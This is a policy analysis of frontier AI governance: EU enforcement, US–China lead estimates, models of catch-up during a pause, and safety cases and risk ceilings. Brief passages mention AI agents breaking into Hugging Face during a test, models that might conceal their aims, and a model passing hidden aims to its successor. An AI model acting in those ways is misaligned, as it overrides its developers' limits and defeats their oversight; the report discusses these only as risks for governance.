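American policy can also keep models out of Europe. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its public model Fable and the restricted version of its model Mythos. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a bigger barrier for Europeans than regulation. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month wait.

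### Enforcement and delay

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so an American lab has far more to lose by breaking the EU's rules than California's.

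So far the Commission has mostly asked for information, and it sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on safety and security, sent to some of the most advanced developers, and another on copyright and training data, sent to more than 30 companies. Arab 48 instead links the 30 companies to the safety and security requests, and says Chinese companies also received requests. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

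In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. The threat of exclusion gives the floor much of its force abroad, but nobody yet knows whether the Commission would exclude a model that thousands of European businesses depend on.

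The EU has postponed another large part of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

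Politics probably contributed to the delay as well. CEPA, a think tank, reported that Sweden's prime minister had called the rules "confusing" and asked for a pause, in an article whose headline mentioned a "Washington effect". Crum also describes pressure from the Trump administration and European companies. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a Washington effect unlikely because they did not expect the United States to write stricter rules than the EU, but American pressure may have helped to delay the EU's rules.

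The Omnibus left Europe's minimum duties for frontier developers in place, but it postponed the rules that Siegmann and Anderljung expected to spread most readily to other countries. Nobody can properly test that part of their forecast until at least the end of 2027.

### Which governments followed

Few governments have copied the Act closely. Almada cites Colorado, whose AI law American lawyers have described as influenced by the EU, and a Brazilian bill that used the Act as its framework. South Korea and Japan avoided its stricter requirements, and China largely took its own approach. The Trump administration has opposed European digital rules that it considers unfair. This record ends in early 2025 and shows less influence than the forecast suggested, especially on China.

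Similar laws don't prove that one government copied another. Crum suggests that regulators facing a new technology learn from one another's experiments, with nobody in charge. Almada notes that many of them start from the same concepts, such as the OECD's definition of an AI system. American state laws for frontier developers resemble the EU's safety rules, but California's lawmakers could have written similar rules by looking at what the labs already did.

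The EU doesn't seem to rely on its market alone to spread its ideas about AI. According to Uuk, it renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections in November 2026 and is raising the subject at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Successful diplomacy would also spread European ideas, but unlike a market-access condition, it would need other governments to agree.

### Where the mechanism stops

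A rule on sales does little to control a model that a company never sells. Recital 97 of the AI Act leaves out models that a developer uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and people's rights aren't affected. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, which helps if the developer plans to sell it in Europe. But a lab could keep its best model for AI research and sell Europeans a weaker one. California can ask about internal use because so many of the labs are there.

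Models that anyone can download are harder still to keep out. An open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from the AI Act's safety duties, so a Chinese lab that releases one in Europe breaks the law if it ignores those duties. But collecting a fine from a company with no European business would be difficult, and removing the official download wouldn't delete the copies people had already made.

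The EU can put pressure on companies that host or distribute other developers' AI products. Its ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, took effect on December 2, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reported that the Commission immediately asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services. The EU could similarly press cloud companies and websites that host a dangerous open model. This would probably keep most businesses from using the model, but not a determined criminal.

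CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a scenario in which open-model developers gradually adopt more responsible release practices because they care about their reputation and want market access. That seems plausible for a Chinese lab that also wants to sell paid services to European companies. A lab that gives its models away and earns its money in China has less reason to adopt such practices.

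A company can vary a product by country and even by device. Apple withheld the new version of Siri from iPhones and iPads in the EU but offered it there on Macs. It launched in the UK but not in China, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. A frontier lab could do the same with safeguards. It could run one set of dangerous-capability tests for the whole world but switch on a filter for harmful requests only for European users. Everyone would benefit from the tests, but people outside Europe could still get harmful answers that affect Europeans.

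### Why a pace limit stays at home

A cap on training compute applies only within the jurisdiction that sets it, so a European cap would just handicap Mistral. Bradford's conditions don't extend its reach, because they describe what companies will do to keep customers, and foreign labs could exceed the cap and still sell in Europe. Even an American cap, which would slow most frontier development, wouldn't bind the foreign labs that compete with American ones abroad.

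A country could turn the limit into a rule about sales by refusing any model whose training exceeded it. For example, the EU and some partners could agree to allow no training run above 10^27 operations, and bar models from bigger runs from their markets. The EU already has rules of this kind. Since 2013, it has banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals to meet EU rules, wherever the testing took place. The AI Act also requires developers to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and recital 106 applies this wherever they train their models.

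The simple version of such a ban would have little effect on training. Labs already sell models of several sizes, so they could offer a smaller one in Europe and the largest everywhere else. In the formula, d would be close to zero. A lab could even train the smaller model on the outputs of the larger one, so the rule would have to cover a model's own training run and those of any models that helped train it, directly or indirectly.

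A tougher version would refuse every product from any company that had trained a model above the limit, so a company could no longer avoid the limit by making a separate European version. It would have to compare the profit it earns in the refusing countries with what the limit would cost it elsewhere. If those countries provide 20% of its profit, obeying pays only if the limit costs less than a quarter of its profit elsewhere. If they provide half, obeying pays unless the limit would eliminate all of its profit elsewhere.

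These figures count only current profit, which is probably not what drives a race to build very capable AI. A company that expects such a system to be worth many times its present sales might readily give up the European market. Losing access to that market would not hurt a state programme that sells nothing. American labs are the most exposed to pressure from Europe, and Chinese labs with a large home market are less so, which means the rule could slow the leader more than the follower.

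The refusing countries would suffer too, because their companies would have to use weaker models than their foreign competitors do, and the gap would widen for as long as others kept advancing. These countries would also need to know how much compute a foreign lab had used. The open letter to EU leaders calls for the ability to check developers' claims about compute, which suggests that the EU can't yet do this well enough.

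### Whether trade law would allow it

Other countries could challenge such a ban under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, though it wouldn't necessarily be illegal. The EU has promised foreign companies access to its market for computer services, a promise that probably covers models sold over the internet. A ban that applied to everyone would still fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, and their governments could call it disguised discrimination. The EU could answer that WTO rules on services allow measures necessary to protect human life or public order, but it would have to show that a less restrictive rule, such as a safety test, wouldn't provide enough protection.

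The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp imports from countries that didn't make their fishing fleets protect sea turtles. In 1998, the WTO's appeal judges accepted the ban's purpose but ruled against the way the United States applied it, because it had insisted on essentially its own methods and had negotiated seriously with some exporters but not others. In 2001, the judges accepted a revised version that allowed equally effective methods and came with serious efforts to reach an international agreement. The case is only a guide, because it concerned goods and an exception for natural resources that the services rules lack. It suggests that a ban would stand a better chance if the limit came from an agreement open to every country, and if foreign developers could meet it under comparable rules at home.

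Retaliation is likely to be a greater obstacle than a lawsuit. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. The EU and China have joined a substitute arrangement for appeals, so China could pursue a case to the end. The United States has not joined, and it would be more likely to respond with tariffs or by restricting Europe's access to American models. Refusing market access would therefore be risky for Europe if it acted alone. If the United States had already accepted the limit, that risk would largely disappear, and the refusing countries could use access to their combined markets to press the developers still outside the agreement.

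## How quickly a rival catches up with a country that slows alone

How long the United States could safely slow down alone depends on its lead over China and how fast China would close it. Most estimates put the lead between four and nine months, but they don't all measure the same thing.

### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies have made every model at the top of this index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes the seven-month gap as the starting point for a possible treaty.

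For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025 and scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, almost the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had come out in April and scored 144.9. DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind by this comparison. Both scores have a margin of error of roughly three points either way, so a lag estimated from one pair could easily be off by a month or more. Epoch dates models by their release, so if American labs keep finished models to themselves for longer than Chinese labs do, the true lead is longer than the index suggests.

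Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open models have been four months behind on Epoch AI's index since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates that open models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. These are only indirect measures of China's position, since some open models are American, but the strongest have mostly been Chinese. The cyber estimate covers a narrower set of skills than Epoch's index, but it relates directly to one of the dangers a slowdown would be meant to address.

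The gap may have widened in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch comparison that put GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could reach nine months. The United States had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies. American labs had also made it harder to train one model on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation. The nine-month figure is a projection that depends on these obstacles working.

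Public rankings can make the gap between Chinese and American models look small or large. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on an index run by the company Artificial Analysis when it launched in July 2026 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the best Chinese models around 3% behind their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. By late November, the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index scored 47 points and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. New American models and changes in how Artificial Analysis calculates its scores each explain some of the difference.

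Percentages are a poor measure of the gap between rival models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) quotes a Stanford figure of 2.7%, based on ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. If the leading model had a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and on the usual scale people would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6%, even though the votes would be the same.

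The American lead in computing power is much larger. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, reports Epoch's estimate that the United States received about 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide between 2022 and June 2026, while China received less than 10%. China got 18% of the chips, but they were weaker on average. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so they exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

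A country's lead in months depends on more than its advantage in compute. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that a sixteenfold advantage would be worth about 13 months if Chinese labs didn't distil American models. The Institute puts the actual lead at six and a half months, so by its estimate distillation halves the lead. The 13-month figure also depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grew fivefold a year, the rate used earlier to convert costs into delays, a sixteenfold advantage would be worth about 21 months.

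### From a lead to a catch-up time

A simple estimate is that a country with a six-month lead can stop for six months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judging that an American pause alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt. Amodei likewise treats the lead as the limit on how much democracies can slow down, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

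*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so Chinese labs would gradually run out of things to copy.

Gan turns this idea into a formula. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, every month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap G between the two countries. When the leader halts, the gap changes at the rate

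dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap is G₀ at the start, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

For example, if capability is measured in months of the leader's normal progress, a six-month lead is a gap of 6. A follower that has been keeping pace advances by 1 each month. If 0.2 of this comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, δ must be about 0.8/6 = 0.133, or 13% of the gap each month. The catch-up time is then ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months.

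| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes about two and a half months of the gap in the first three months, but less than one month of it in the last three, because by then it has almost nothing left to copy and depends on its own research.

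The ratio of catch-up time to lead depends only on p, the share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion when the leader halted. The ratio is −ln(1 − p)/p. For Epoch's average lead of seven months, it gives these results:

| Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| 25% | 8 months |
| 50% | 10 months |
| 80% | 14 months |
| 94% | 21 months |

Most of the difference between MIRI's estimate of six months and the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year is therefore about how much China copies. If Chinese labs could maintain their speed with nobody ahead to copy, MIRI's estimate would be about right. A 12-month catch-up time implies that diffusion from the leader supplies 58% of China's progress if the lead is eight months, and 94% if it is four.

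The formula holds the follower's own research speed constant. In Gan's full simulation, the follower's research speeds up as it gets more compute and as AI does more of the research. If the leader starts six months ahead and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, the follower catches up in 12 months. If diffusion supplies 41%, it catches up in 7.6 months. A follower with as much research capacity as the leader, and no help from diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the six-month lead because the follower would have more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress.

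China's other strengths would probably not speed up its own research much during a short pause. Qian argues that China's abundant electricity can't make up for the advanced chips it lacks, and that talent still flows mainly towards the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. But more of them might leave if the United States stopped developing frontier AI.

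A sudden supply of chips would matter more. Finke notes that the fastest expansion of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one takes 12 months. A follower that found a new source of chips could therefore speed up its research before a year-long pause ended.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows to a steady speed v, instead of halting, adds v to the gap each month. The gap then moves towards a resting size of

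G* = (v − a) / δ

If v is at least as large as a, this is zero or more and the follower never overtakes. Otherwise, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes first. The threshold is a, the speed of the follower's own research, because the follower stops gaining from diffusion as it draws level.

In the example above, a is 0.2, so the leader could slow to a fifth of its normal speed and remain ahead. At half speed, the gap would settle at a little over two months' worth of progress. If the leader then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in about seven months, instead of the 12 it would need if the leader had not slowed first. If the leader instead slowed to a tenth of its normal speed, it would lose its lead after about 16 months.

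A leader moving at exactly the threshold speed stays ahead, but its lead shrinks towards zero. A government that wanted time to respond to bad news, such as an accident in its own labs or a surprise advance by its rival, would have to keep its developers moving well above that speed.

In the full simulation, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. Gan assumes that four times the research compute only doubles the speed, so the leader can match the follower's research with less than 2% of its usual research compute. The leader could therefore cut capability research from half of all its compute to 0.86% and keep its lead. In one simulation where the leader's share is 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

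### What a one-sided pause does to the danger

Gan applies the model to a scenario that begins when AI can automate the engineering work behind machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get through this period and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe along the way, defined as a catastrophic failure or humans losing control of AI. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

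If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its research compute into safety, the chance falls to 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%, so on these numbers it hardly matters whether the follower joins the pause.

The results are so close because the follower catches up only at the end of the leader's pause. Installed compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so the leader restarts with four times the compute it had before the pause and finishes first. Three quarters of the leader's danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability, and the follower doesn't get far into that half before the leader finishes. The follower accounts for 10 of the 29 percentage points.

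Most of the benefit comes from the safety research, not the delay itself. If the leader spends the 12 months using all of its compute to serve customers, the chance of a catastrophe is 71%, not much lower than in a race.

A mutual pause has a clearer advantage if it lasts longer. The leader loses first place if it pauses alone for more than 12 months, but two countries that pause together can stay paused for as long as their agreement holds. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe to 7%, and a 36-month one lowers it to 2.3%.

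A country that loses its lead during a pause could still win the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader waits for 36 months and the follower overtakes it. The leader still reaches the end of the period first, less than four months after restarting. By then it has 64 times its original compute, and the follower has had nobody to copy since taking the lead. Winning later would matter less if the follower could use its temporary lead to do lasting harm.

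### If finishing first does not end the danger

These percentages depend on the strong assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. Gan suggests it might do so through some kind of defensive intervention, and makes clear that this is an assumption and not a result of the model.

The leader would need AI it could trust, and would have to use it to stop or contain a rival's programme without starting a war and before that programme caused a disaster. This may seem plausible to someone who thinks very capable AI would give its owner overwhelming power, but anyone who expects several countries to go on developing such systems side by side should not rely on the 29%.

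If each country's programme continues to the end with its own risks, an unrestrained race has a 99% chance of a catastrophe and the 12-month one-sided pause has a 94% chance. The leader makes its programme safer, but the follower keeps going, and Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows only half as fast. The 24-month mutual pause also leaves a much higher risk, 79% instead of the 7% under the original assumption, because both countries resume afterwards and the follower must still get through the dangerous period.

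The chance of a catastrophe after the one-sided pause depends heavily on how the follower then handles safety. It would be 62% instead of 94% if the follower's safety knowledge grew as fast as the leader's normally does, and 47% if the follower kept its slower rate but adopted half of the leader's safety progress. In an unrestrained race, either change would lower the risk only to 94%. A pause by one country could therefore reduce the risk much more if that country published what it learned about safety and its rival used it.

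### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan's paper is a single preprint, and the AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, the length of the lead and the year that China would need to catch up. The project offered the 75% and the 18 months "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to make safe.

The 12-month catch-up time is therefore an input to the model, so the model's results aren't evidence for it. Gan calculated the 81% share for diffusion, rather than measuring it, as the share needed for a six-month lead to be consistent with a 12-month catch-up.

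Judging by the compute figures, this share may be too high. In Gan's scenario, the follower does as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. Epoch's estimates suggest that China has received about a seventh as much new AI computing power as the United States. If China used it as efficiently, Gan's square-root rule would put its own research at about 38% of American speed, rather than the scenario's 13%. In simulations with that level of research, the catch-up time is around eight months. A leader that wanted to keep its position could then cut its speed by a little over 60%, but not by 87%.

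This check is rough, because Chinese labs may get less out of each unit of compute or need a larger share of it to serve customers, and both countries divide their chips among competing companies. But it suggests a year is closer to the optimistic end of the range for the United States than to the middle.

The results also depend on how quickly AI would advance at full speed. When Gan lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 36, the follower still needs about a year to catch a halted leader. A one-sided pause then helps less, because the leader can stop for only about a year in total before losing its lead, and a year is a smaller share of the longer period. Even when the pause starts at the best moment, nearly 15 months into the period, the chance of a catastrophe is 49% instead of 29%.

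### Whether the rival would slow down too

The formula quantifies the argument in *America First* that a slower American industry would also slow China's. In the six-month example, the follower takes 12 months to make what would normally be six months of progress, so its average speed falls by half. The AI Futures Project expects domestic limits on American developers to slow China in the same way.

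Recent reports give this some support. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with new American defences against distillation, though several leading Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to it. Chinese developers also lost access to rented chips at about the same time, so any slowdown in their releases couldn't be attributed to those defences alone.

The formula assumes that diffusion steadily closes part of the gap each month, but a rival could close almost all of it in a day by stealing the weights of the leader's best model. The AI Futures Project points out that poor security also weakens the case for racing, because China could obtain a new American capability soon after American companies developed it.

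A follower might also respond to the leader's pause, but in Gan's simulations it continues at full speed with the same safety programme whatever the leader does. The AI Futures Project thinks China might choose to regulate too, because China also wants AI development to be safe. But a rival that saw a chance to win might take more risks.

Earlier models of AI races focus on that choice. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams that differ in skill. Each team chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus caution builds the AI, which is safe with probability s. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

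Suppose that two teams know each other's skill, and that the leading team is ahead by Δ. The other team can win by choosing a caution just below s − Δ. Doing so pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore stay in front only if

s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and the greatest possible enmity, e = 1, the leader has room for a caution of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, it has room for 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. A team has more room for caution when its lead is larger, as in Gan's model, and also when losing matters less to its rival.

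Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams can become more reckless when they know more about one another's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects the safety choices of competing countries, and how much those choices depend on whether winning the race is decisive.

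Gan adds calendar time and diffusion to this literature, which lets researchers ask how many months a pause could last. But a follower that cut safety work to exploit the leader's pause would be more dangerous than the one in Gan's simulations, and might catch up sooner if it moved the compute from safety to capability research. The 29% for a one-sided pause would then be too low, even if the first country to finish could end the danger from both.

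## When a safety floor becomes a limit on pace

A safety floor can slow a country's developers a great deal without capping compute or capability. If a law forbids a company to continue training until it proves that its system is safe, and nobody knows how to prove that, the law stops training just as a moratorium would. A law that requires companies to publish a safety plan is also a safety floor on paper, but it slows hardly anyone.

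Safety minimums and limits on pace therefore lie on one scale. A rule's place on it depends on whether a frontier developer can comply today and, if not, how long compliance would take.

### What a frontier developer can comply with now

Large developers can meet disclosure duties almost at once. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single document explaining how its practices meet both California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The document uses the term "systemic" risk for the dangers that either one covers. OpenAI based it on its existing safety policy, so most of the work was probably writing.

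Even a disclosure law can require a company to pause development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that they set conditions for halting development if safeguards were too weak. SB 53 makes a large developer follow the framework it publishes, so a company that included such a condition could break the law by continuing development once the condition is met, though it could also leave the condition out of its framework.

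A security standard can also stop work, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026. The company had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have what it classes as critical hacking ability. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks while the company secured its research systems. It also began requiring its strictest security for all work on Astra, and many jobs stayed paused until they met that standard.

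Moving jobs to safer systems is engineering work, and a company can usually estimate how long it will take. But OpenAI held back its largest planned training run partly because it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model reliably does what its developers intend, and nobody can set a date for getting that evidence. OpenAI itself judged when the evidence was sufficient, and it restarted the run on August 28.

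A law could demand this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended them to AI companies and regulators, but discussed what still had to happen before they could substantially inform decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still called the debate about them "nascent".

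The time a developer needs to make a safety case depends on what its model can do. If a model is too weak to help anyone build a biological weapon, tests can perhaps show that within weeks. If it is capable enough to help, the developer has to show that its safeguards will hold against people who try to get round them. If the model might also conceal its aims, the developer would have to show that it won't act against the developer. The same law could therefore cause a three-week delay one year and stop training the next. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, requested mandatory "capability-based" national rules on OpenAI's behalf. Such rules would probably become harder to satisfy as models improved.

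Regulators can't yet say clearly what would count as proof. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, notes that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control, self-improving AI or even cyber and biological capabilities. The framework relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it, and leaves a federal testing body to develop the methods later with the companies it will test. Under such a standard, a regulator could accept almost any document or reject them all, depending on how strict it is.

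### Six measures on the scale

The table runs from the measures that slow developers least to those that could slow them most.

| Measure | Delay | Does it bind foreign sellers? | Benefit if rivals ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Almost none | Yes, as a condition of sale | Outsiders can check the plans of the labs it covers |
| Incident reports | None | Yes, for models sold in the country | Early warning of accidents at home |
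| Outside audits | None, unless a release has to wait for the report | Yes on paper, but auditors need access to labs abroad | Domestic labs are likelier to follow their own plans |
| Pre-release testing with a hold | The length of the hold, or longer if the model fails | Yes, and open models too if websites must check them | Less misuse of new models, until unregulated ones match them |
| Required safety case | From weeks to indefinite, depending on the model | Yes for sales, but not for training abroad | Safer domestic labs, unless the delay outlasts the country's lead |
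| Government ceiling on estimated risk | Unknown in advance, and 12 to 52 months in the simulations described below | No, because it governs how a company operates | Can be negative if it slows the leader late |

Audits are among the easier safety minimums for a country to adopt alone because auditors can examine a company's practices while its researchers keep working. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more demanding audits that would cover security practices as well as safety, and researchers could keep working during those too.

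A hold before release is the first measure that could keep a finished model off the market. Under Amodei's proposal, outside testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If testers agreed on the methods, the tests might take weeks. The United States already holds back some models without such a law. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes US export controls as a "de-facto licensing regime" through which officials decide whether a model goes to the public, to approved users or to nobody.

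Requiring developers to meet a safety requirement before they continue training a model would slow research more than delaying its release does, but it would also cover the dangers of a model that is never released.

### The AI Futures Project's safety-case regime

The AI Futures Project proposes licensing a company's whole operation according to the danger it poses. Several independent assessors would have the same access as employees at each frontier company. They would estimate the chance that the company causes a catastrophe over a coming period, considering how it plans to handle surprises such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected. The government would average these estimates and require every company to keep its average below a limit.

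Gan borrowed the scenario from the project's worked example, in which 18 months of full-speed development carry a 75% chance of a catastrophe. The regime reduces that chance to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the project puts the permitted risk at roughly 1% per company per month.

A monthly risk limit doesn't cap the total risk unless something also limits the number of months. Three companies that each run a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe for 18 months create a 42% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁴), close to the project's figure. If the regime stretched the 18 months to 30, the same monthly risk would add up to 60%, and each company would have to average a little under 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%.

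The project admits that 1% is enormously high. It cites an American aviation standard that allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the catastrophe would be much worse than a plane crash.

The regime is attractive because it rewards companies for becoming safer, which may not require slowing down. A company could earn permission to advance by building models whose reasoning humans can read, even if they were less efficient, or by paying for better monitoring. If it caught a model trying to pass its hidden aims to its successor, it would have a reason to withdraw that model at once.

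The regime depends on assessors who can reliably quantify the risk. METR's risk report on AI companies gives no numerical estimates, and no frontier developer could show today that it complies with the regime. Companies would press assessors to lower their estimates, and the project warns that a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked.

### How long a risk ceiling takes to satisfy

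A limit on risk leads to a delay of unknown length. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates the minimum. Suppose that without any safety research, the final model would be R times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, and that research can reduce the danger at a rate of r per month. The developer needs at least

months = ln(R) / r

In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's numbers, R is about 57. If all of the developer's compute goes to safety research, r is 0.236 and the minimum is about 17 months. That seems feasible for a leader that needs 18 months at full speed and has another 12 before its rival catches up. But if safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the minimum rises to 34 months, and no plan can meet the ceiling within the 30 months available.

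Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In Gan's simulations of a developer that slows down just enough to respect the ceiling, the delay is 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. A legislature that chose a ceiling to avoid a strict pace limit could therefore impose a stricter one by accident. By contrast, a government that caps the share of compute used for research knows how much delay it is imposing but not how much safety it will get.

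### Why slowing late can backfire

The AI Futures Project prefers most of the slowing to come late, when AI is most dangerous and most useful for safety research. But in Gan's simulations with a racing follower, a monthly risk ceiling backfires because the slowing comes late.

The ceiling lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the chance that either country causes one from 80% to 97%. The table compares the ceiling with other rules the leader could adopt alone.

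| Rule for the leader | Global chance of a catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | If both programmes run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| None (both countries race) | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| AI research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| 25% of compute for safety research, with the increase taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |

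The ceiling makes no difference for about 13 months, because the leader's models aren't yet dangerous enough to reach it. After that, the leader needs about 17 more months to finish, instead of five at full speed, and during that time it has highly capable models that carry a risk of nearly 5% a month. The follower isn't under any ceiling, so it gets close enough that it would catch up within six weeks if the leader stopped. By then it also has very capable models, but it has learned less than the leader about making them safe. Its contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

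The leader stays ahead throughout this simulation. A limit on pace that kept the United States ahead of China, as the AI Futures Project intends, could still make a catastrophe more likely.

Under the steady 5% and 25% split, which leaves 70% of compute for customers, the leader slows from the start. Gan's equations imply that the leader finishes in 33 months instead of 18. About 14 of the 15 extra months fall in the first half of the rise in capability, which accounts for only a quarter of the danger at full speed. The second half takes four months instead of three. By the halfway point, the leader's extra safety research has cut the danger of a given model developed at a given speed to about 6% of what it would have been without the rule. Most of the remaining risk comes from the follower.

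A minimum share of compute for safety research would be very expensive for the leader, but it would not slow the leader down or reduce its lead. In the simulation where the risk falls to 57%, the leader spends 25% of its compute on safety research instead of 5%. The extra compute comes from what it used to serve customers, so it loses almost half of the compute that earns its revenue, but its capability research continues at full speed.

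A regulator would have trouble enforcing either share, because a company could label capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results of their safety work and most of the code, so they would gain little by passing off valuable research as safety work. It still assumes that some of this work would improve capabilities, by as much as spending another 5% of compute on research would. By Gan's square-root rule, that would shorten the 33 months to about 28.

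Gan's ranking also depends on the assumption that a month of safety research is equally productive early and late. If more capable AI makes safety research much more productive, delaying late becomes more valuable. The companion paper on ceilings tests, without a rival, ten versions of the relationship between AI capability and safety research productivity. Compute splits reduce the leader's risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the ceiling's effect ranges from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. The AI Futures Project accepts that slowing early may also be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models.

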